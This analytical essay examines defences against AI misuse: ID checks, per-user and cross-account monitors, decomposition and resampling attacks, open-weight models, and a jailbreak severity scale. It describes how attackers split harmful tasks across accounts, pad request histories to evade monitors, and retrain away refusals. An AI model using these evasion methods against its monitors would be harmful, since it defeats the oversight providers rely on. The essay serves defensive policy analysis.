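Government IDs are much harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for one, sometimes with a selfie, before a customer can use certain models, features or programmes. Businesses may also have to supply official records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block the access of anyone who tries to verify more.

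The rule was looser in April 2025, when Singh reported in *Business Standard* that one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days. Under a limit of five strikes per organisation, one person could have verified four organisations a year and made 20 attempts, with about a 2% chance of success if each attempt had a 0.1% chance (p). Limiting each person to one organisation reduces this to five attempts and a 0.5% chance. But someone who fails the check keeps their existing access, so the restriction protects only products that require verification.

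Anthropic is introducing identity checks more selectively. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks and other safety measures. They need a physical government ID and possibly a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but says it keeps no copies and does not train models on them.

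An Anthropic spokesperson described a narrower purpose for the ID checks in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The checks would apply to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal.

When a provider checks identity largely determines whom the check affects. In the cost model, about 3,650 out of a million honest users reached a fifth flag in a month. If the provider asked for ID at that point instead of banning them, only those honest users would have to show it, and most could presumably return. But an attacker could ignore the request and continue from another account. To limit the number of accounts, the provider has to check ID before the first attempt, so every honest user of the model has to show it too. A compromise is to require ID only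 for the models or features that could do the most harm.

Even then, an attacker may be able to buy an account that someone else has verified. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes one shop that advertises TikTok accounts as already verified under China's real-name rules. Another sells high-trust Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Neither example involves an AI service, so neither shows what a verified OpenAI or Claude account would cost. They suggest that an ID check makes accounts more expensive but not impossible to buy.

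### Monitoring one account's requests together

Besides making accounts harder to get, a provider can look for patterns across many requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach against decomposition attacks, in which an attacker divides a harmful task into questions that look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. GPT-5 correctly answered only 1.3% of the paper's 50 harmful biology questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A weaker model then broke each question into parts, used GPT-5's answers to choose from a list of options, and was right up to 51% of the time.

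In the study, Meta's Llama Guard 3, a filter that judges one prompt at a time, had trouble with these fragments. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a harmless one, was 0.60 on the fragments and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Guessing gives 0.5. Training the filter on similar examples raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of individual prompts. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and a language model reviews them together. With the larger of two reviewing models, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A simpler monitor that looked only at recent prompts failed when the attacker added enough harmless ones. The monitor that kept older prompts did better, but the added harmless prompts still increased its false alarms considerably.

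This defence depends on the provider knowing which requests come from the same person. The 2025 study assumes that each user has one stable account, but acknowledges that a determined attacker could switch between several. It argues that switching would cost the attacker money and might look unusual, and suggests that providers consider stronger identity or payment checks.

### Monitoring across accounts

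Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, drop the assumption of a single account. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary safety monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from all users.
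3. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious activity from other sessions, the system selects the most suspicious related requests.
4. A language model reads these together and decides whether to allow the new request.

The last two steps are rare enough that about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than before.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding cyberattacks among ordinary coding and web conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor detected 66% of the attacks while refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor detected 55% at the same rate of false refusals. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the detection rate was 81% to 87%, with 2% to 3% of harmless conversations refused.

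Those false refusals would be a serious problem on a real service, where harmful traffic is probably much rarer than one in 100. At a false refusal rate of 1.5%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse about 15,000 of them. That rate is also about 30 times the 0.05% that the cost model used for false flags. A provider could still use such a monitor to choose which accounts to review, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

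The result most relevant to resampling came from a separate exercise, in which six testers attacked the monitor for two months using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack even after changing IDs, and each new attempt added evidence. But changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests over several clusters, a problem the researchers then tried to correct.

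In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had defeated safety classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took 660,000 to 800,000 queries, cost a few hundred dollars, and used accounts exempt from bans. The paper advised providers to monitor for suspicious patterns across requests.

A provider could apply the same idea to its limits by counting attempts at each harmful request across all accounts. Six hundred accounts with five strikes each look unremarkable individually, but 3,000 versions of one rare request stand out. The provider could then send further versions to a stricter classifier. This would work less well for a common harmful request, because thousands of unrelated people may send it, and a stricter classifier would also block more honest questions on the same subject.

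### When honest users ask for the same things

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the attacker splits a task into harmless-looking pieces and sends each from an account that the provider can't link to the others. Honest users make the same requests for ordinary reasons.

The theorem assumes that the defender has unlimited computing power, sees all requests so far, and knows which accounts the service can link and which piece of a harmful task each request would supply. The defender lacks only the knowledge of who will combine the answers. The main assumption, called role exchangeability, is that nothing the defender can see distinguishes the attacker's request for a piece from honest users' requests for the same piece. If 20 honest users and one attacker ask for the same piece, each of the 21 requests is equally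 likely to be the attacker's.

Suppose also that the attacker gets one attempt at each piece. The lowest success rate to which any defender can hold the attacker is then

max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the number of honest requests that the defender blocks on average. To stop a task, the defender only has to withhold one piece, and it does best to choose the one that the fewest honest users want. D is the number of honest requests for those pieces, added up over all the tasks. In the example with 20 honest users, if no other piece of the task is in less demand, D is 20. Halving the attacker's success rate means blocking ten honest requests, and stopping the attack completely means blocking all 20.

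Sun and colleagues built a set of 91 programming tasks that amount to cyberattacks, made up of 365 pieces, and collected 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. D is 1,998 here, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the honest requests. If the defender may block only 1% of them, the formula gives the attacker a success rate of about 94%.

The defender does much better if honest users return from accounts it recognises while attackers always use new ones, because it can then be suspicious of new accounts. In the most favourable case, it stops every single-attempt attack while blocking only 0.8% of honest requests.

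Retries remove this advantage. If the defender can block at most 1% of honest requests, the attacker's success rate in that favourable arrangement rises from zero with one attempt per piece to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The attacker sees whether each request is allowed or blocked, and so learns which wordings and accounts get through. The defender learns nothing comparable, because it never finds out whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user. If the attacker's best version of a request gets through with probability r, the resampling formula gives the chance of obtaining that piece within R independent tries as 1 − (1 − r)^R. Unless r is zero for at least one necessary piece, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually obtain them all. If honest requests look the same, making r zero means refusing that piece to everyone.

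The 37% and 92% figures depend partly on how the provider counts false denials. An honest user who retries and fails sixteen times adds sixteen blocked requests, so capping false denials at 1% of requests lets the provider permanently turn away only about 0.06% of honest users. If the cap applied to the share of honest users turned away instead, retries would not worsen the formula's trade-off. The provider could then block more than 1% of requests, but it would have to recognise every new version of a piece and keep blocking it.

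In the experiments, the defences could refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies tested, which included one with no defence for comparison, stopped the attacks within both caps. In the best practical result, the attacker still succeeded 97.6% of the time after one attempt. An adaptation of the 2026 clustering monitor blocked practically nothing within the caps. A defence given the exact piece each request supplied could stop every attack, but only by refusing 22% of the matching honest requests. On kinds of task new to the defences, the attacker succeeded at least 99% of the time after one attempt and always after two.

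### Why the studies disagree

The three studies make different assumptions about what the provider can see.

| | Brown and colleagues (2025) | Brown and colleagues (2026) | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the provider links an attacker's requests | By account | By similarity | It can't |
| What honest users ask for | Permitted questions on related subjects | Ordinary coding and web tasks | The same pieces as the attacker |
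| Can the attacker retry after a block? | No, the user loses access | In the tests by human attackers | Yes |

Monitoring looked promising where an attacker's requests shared an account or stood out from other traffic. Sun and colleagues study a deliberately severe setting in which neither is true. They acknowledge that how often honest users ask for the same pieces, and how well providers can link accounts, cannot be determined from public data. Their experiment also used generated honest requests rather than real ones. The theorem therefore establishes a limit on monitoring in a hard case, but it cannot be used to estimate how often monitoring fails in practice.

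Resampling is usually easier for the provider to handle. Each attempt, unlike a piece of a divided task, is a request the provider wants to refuse, and few honest users send the same one, so the provider can block it without knowing who sent it or where the answer will go. An attacker can still use new accounts to reset the strike count and keep learning from refusals, but the theorem does not imply that stopping this must harm honest users.

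The exception is work such as penetration testing, where professionals and attackers may ask for the same thing in nearly the same words. Treating the two as interchangeable is then a fair approximation even for a single request, so the provider needs other evidence of who is asking.

### Privacy, access and mistaken links

Collecting that evidence can harm people who have done nothing wrong. SC Media reports that Anthropic's policy covers a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry, and that users had already criticised how long Persona keeps data. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) raises similar concerns about biometric data. People whose facial data is stolen cannot change their faces as they would a password. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner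 may also prefer not to attach a passport to the conversation, even if the company promises not to misuse it.

ID checks also exclude people. OpenAI accepts only unexpired physical documents from supported countries, and its staff cannot override a failed result. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (October 2026) reported that several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

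Linking accounts by indirect signs avoids asking users for identity documents, but it can link the accounts of strangers. *Paid for ChatGPT Plus, but I’m blocked from using Codex*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a subscriber who couldn't verify a phone number. The underlying error message referred to suspicious behaviour from "phone numbers similar to yours". This is one person's account, but the problem is likely to recur wherever honest users share a phone company, an office network or a university with fraudsters.

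Linking accounts by mistake is especially harmful if the provider also adds up their strikes. In the cost model, a user who averaged one false flag a month had a 0.4% chance of reaching the five that trigger a lockout. If the provider wrongly treats ten such users as one person, they average ten false flags between them and have a 97% chance of being locked out. A shared payment card might justify a combined count, but similar phone numbers or questions should lead at most to a review.

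Monitoring across accounts creates its own privacy problem, because the provider has to compare each customer's requests with everyone else's. It can't do this fully for customers whose requests it has agreed not to keep. Storing only a numerical summary of each request would reveal less to anyone who read it, but the final step of the 2026 monitor needs the actual text.

Sun and colleagues mention several other ways to make identities scarce, including payment, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials. For a privacy-preserving credential, an outside body could check someone's ID and issue a digital proof that the person has no other account, without telling the provider who they are. The provider could then enforce one strike count per person. People without accepted documents would still need another route, and the outside body would have to prevent the sale of credentials.

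## Open-weight models, where no query limit applies

Trying to get past a downloaded model's refusals resembles offline password guessing. The attempts run on the attacker's own machine, so no provider counts them, flags them or closes accounts, and the attacker needs only computing power to continue. The attacker can also remove the refusals by training the model further, so resampling is often unnecessary.

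A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall the copies, whereas a website whose password file has been stolen can ask customers to choose new passwords. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards after a failure and decide who has access.

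### The price of an attempt without accounts

In the cost model, a harmful answer cost about $1,810, of which $1,800 went on replacing banned accounts. An attacker running a private copy has no accounts to replace. AISI priced a test run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another, DeepSeek V4 Pro. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each uses 1,000 tokens, a harmful answer takes a million tokens on average, which would cost 46 cents at the GLM-5.2 rate and about one cent at the DeepSeek rate. These figures use the developers' advertised prices and probably include discounts for text that was processed repeatedly during long test runs. Fresh attempts may therefore cost several times more, but the total would still be far below $1,810.

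DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, and AISI's testers got past the refusal with a small number of repeat attempts.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many people will therefore use a copy run by a hosting company, which can count requests and close accounts like any other provider. But an attacker can pick the host that checks least, or rent the machines and run the model privately. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

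### What a limit on a closed model still protects

A query limit on a closed model protects only capabilities that the best open model lacks. An attacker who can get the same help from an open model for a few dollars has no reason to pay $1,810 for it from a closed one. If the closed model's provider tightens its strike threshold and raises that price to $9,000, this attacker still pays a few dollars, while more honest users lose their accounts.

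A lockout may still stop someone acting on impulse, who may try only the chatbot they already use. A closed model may also make fewer mistakes than an open-weight one, which matters to an attacker who can't recognise a wrong answer. But neither point applies to a patient attacker with some technical skill.

The protection also weakens before an open model has fully caught up. One project in the cost model needed 50 answers at $1,810 each, or $90,500, and the attacker had less than $30,000. If an open model can supply 34 of those answers, the remaining 16 cost $28,960 and the attacker can afford the project. Open models thus reduce the part of a project that has to go through a closed service, which weakens bans against the long projects they are best at obstructing.

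### How far open models lag behind

Researchers estimate the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score on a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a similar Epoch index for cybersecurity, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

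Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI, run their own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June. AISI followed its July estimate for cybersecurity with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

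| Area | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on December 3 | Raschka |
| Overall | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | 175 days when its weights came out | Raschka |
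| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 60.7%. *How far behind are open models?* pools results from 17 benchmarks and finds the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on leaked answers without meaning to, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

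There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and a determined attacker might.

Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would make the technical lag longer, but it hardly matters for query limits, since outsiders can't send requests to an unreleased model.

For biology, public estimates of the lag are hard to find. CAISI found GLM-5.2 much more willing to answer sensitive biology questions than the US models it tested, but did not measure how much GLM-5.2 knew. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper from August 2025, comes closest to measuring ability. OpenAI retrained its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, but the result was still weaker than o3, a closed model it had released 111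 days earlier. The lag for gpt-oss was therefore more than 111 days, but this is weak evidence about the open models of 2026.

### How the protection expires

When a closed model gains a new ability, open models lack it until somebody publishes weights that match it. By Raschka's measure, the general level of Claude Fable 5.1 was protected in this way for 64 days. After a strong open release, open models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day each day until the next such release, so the table gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

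Open-weight models took longer to catch up in cybersecurity. In July 2026, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Less than four months later, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

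Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and says they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with the company's strongest safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations with fewer. On November 4, 148 days later, anyone could download a model that performed comparably on those three tests to the one underlying Fable 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, and three ranges don't cover everything an attacker might want to do. Still, five months is a reasonable first guess at how long the safeguards kept that kind of ability from the public.

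A limit can also be looser if it matters only until an open model will give the same answer. With p = 0.1%, a provider that wanted to keep an attacker's chance of success to 5% over a year could allow only about one attempt a week. If an open model will give the answer after four months, the provider could allow about three. But nobody knows the date in advance. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that closed models had made that spring.

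### The Fable 5 bypass

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards, but the help they obtained was already available from other models. Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same problems to less capable models, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

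Kimi K2.7 is the most important comparison here because its weights are open. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are closed, so their providers can still count attempts and ban accounts. Even the strictest limit on Fable 5 could not have kept these flaws from someone running Kimi K2.7, yet the withdrawal and the stricter classifier burdened honest users.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and didn't explain in its announcement how it ran the comparison. Confirming a known flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program, so the weaker models may have had an advantage that an attacker would lack. The government also had some reason to worry about the bypass itself, whatever it revealed, because a safeguard that fails on a harmless task might fail on a dangerous one. Anthropic answers that a minor jailbreak like this one reaches only the safety margin, not the dangerous abilities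 behind it.

### A draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June, companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria.

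| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
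| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the sum of the scores determines the level. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it.

The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw. By the same logic, the rating of many jailbreaks will fall as open models improve, and a provider could relax the corresponding blocks and strike rules.

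The draft's definition of those alternatives has a weakness. It counts comparable resources that are publicly deployed, which seems to include other companies' closed models. If three closed services can all do something dangerous and no open model can, their query limits together still restrict access to that capability, but each company could point to the other two and rate its own jailbreak as harmless.

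Lowering a jailbreak's score because it needs many retries is right for some attacks and doubtful for others. The criterion is supposed to measure human effort, and resampling takes very little because a program can do it unattended. Retries of that kind are an obstacle only if the provider counts them and acts, so the same jailbreak should score lower on a service with effective bans than on one without. Under the draft, reviewers can raise the level if a single output is severe enough, even if the technique behind it is unreliable.

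### Safeguards inside the weights

A website can prepare for the theft of its password file by choosing a slow hash. The developer of an open-weight model has to act before releasing the weights, and the closest equivalents are leaving dangerous material out of the training data or making the weights harder to retrain.

Filtering the training data has the better record. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood later retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models with earlier defences, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. Resampling is also less useful against a filtered model, because a model that never learned the answer can be wrong every time it complies, while one that knows the answer but usually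 refuses will eventually give it. Filtering is known to fail when somebody supplies the dangerous information, for instance through a search tool, because the model can still use it.

It's less clear that filtering works for cybersecurity, where the dangerous skills overlap with ordinary programming. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Maier calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits frank and unusual for a launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. AISI then found the model comparable to Mythos 5 on three ranges. The model may have been stronger still before the cuts, and writing an exploit is only one part of an attack on a network.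 But the cuts were not enough if the aim was to keep the model well behind closed ones in cyberattacks generally.

Attempts to make weights resist retraining have mostly disappointed. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented in 2025, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined defences that had looked durable in their original tests and found that small changes to the retraining, sometimes just a different random seed, could defeat them. An attacker can keep retraining until one run works, which is another form of resampling, and here too nobody counts the attempts. In July 2026, AISI still described refusal training as often easily reversible for anyone with the weights.

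Tests of an open model's refusals therefore give only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse it, as CAISI points out about its own results. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose.

In its exercise with gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that the safeguards would fail and measured what an attacker could then do with the model. This seems the more sensible basis for deciding whether to release a model. But the developer has to guess how good retraining methods will become, because the weights will still be available when those methods arrive.

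### The case for open weights

AISI is concerned about the risks of open-weight models but also lists their benefits. An organisation can run an open model privately, so its data never reaches the developer, and can adapt the model to its own work. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is possible only with access to the weights.

Open models are also cheaper, which puts pressure on the prices of closed ones. AISI used advertised prices to compare pairs of models on cyber tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, the tasks cost an average of $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a second pair, the costs were $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

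Open-weight models also make customers independent of the provider, which cannot change or withdraw a model they have already downloaded, or lock them out of it. A penetration tester who gets forty false flags a month, or a company whose account a provider has closed without explanation, can carry on with an open model. Open weights thus reduce the harm that strict limits on closed models do to honest users, for the same reason that they make those limits less effective against attackers.

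Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends open release on the evidence so far. Some people had predicted a disaster if a model like Claude Mythos, whose preview Anthropic announced in April 2026, fell into the wrong hands. Lambert regards GLM-5.3 as the open model that reached that level, and more than a month after its release saw little public sign that much had changed. Lambert argues that an open Mythos would have sped up an existing trend rather than caused a sudden break. A wave of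 disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it, and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

### The case for restricting release

AISI's main argument is that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. A provider that underestimates a closed model can add a classifier, ban accounts or take the model offline, as Anthropic did in June, but the developer of an open-weight model can do nothing about copies others have downloaded. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse from open-weight models with dangerous abilities persistent and irreversible. It sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix vulnerabilities before everyone can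 exploit them.

That time may be too short. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the period between the publication of a security fix for the Firefox browser and users receiving the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an exploit is only one step, since an attacker must still get people to visit a malicious website. But criminals already know how to do that, and no provider could have noticed the exploits being developed.

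Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim about defence overstated. Papadatos argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, so giving both the same model helps the gang more, and that the industry therefore "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". US policy doesn't reflect this so far. The White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones.

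Much of the disagreement is about how quickly defenders can adapt. Black October doesn't settle it, because a wave of disclosures could mean that attackers are finding more flaws or that defenders are finding them first. It also doesn't show whether whoever found the flaws used open or closed models.

One possible compromise is to delay releasing the weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service and scheduled the weights for about eleven days later. UK AISI and CAISI used the interval to test K3. During such a delay, the developer can still count attempts, see how people misuse the model and decide to hold the weights back. Eleven days is short compared with the five months for which closed models kept their lead on AISI's ranges, but a longer delay would only make open-weight users wait longer.
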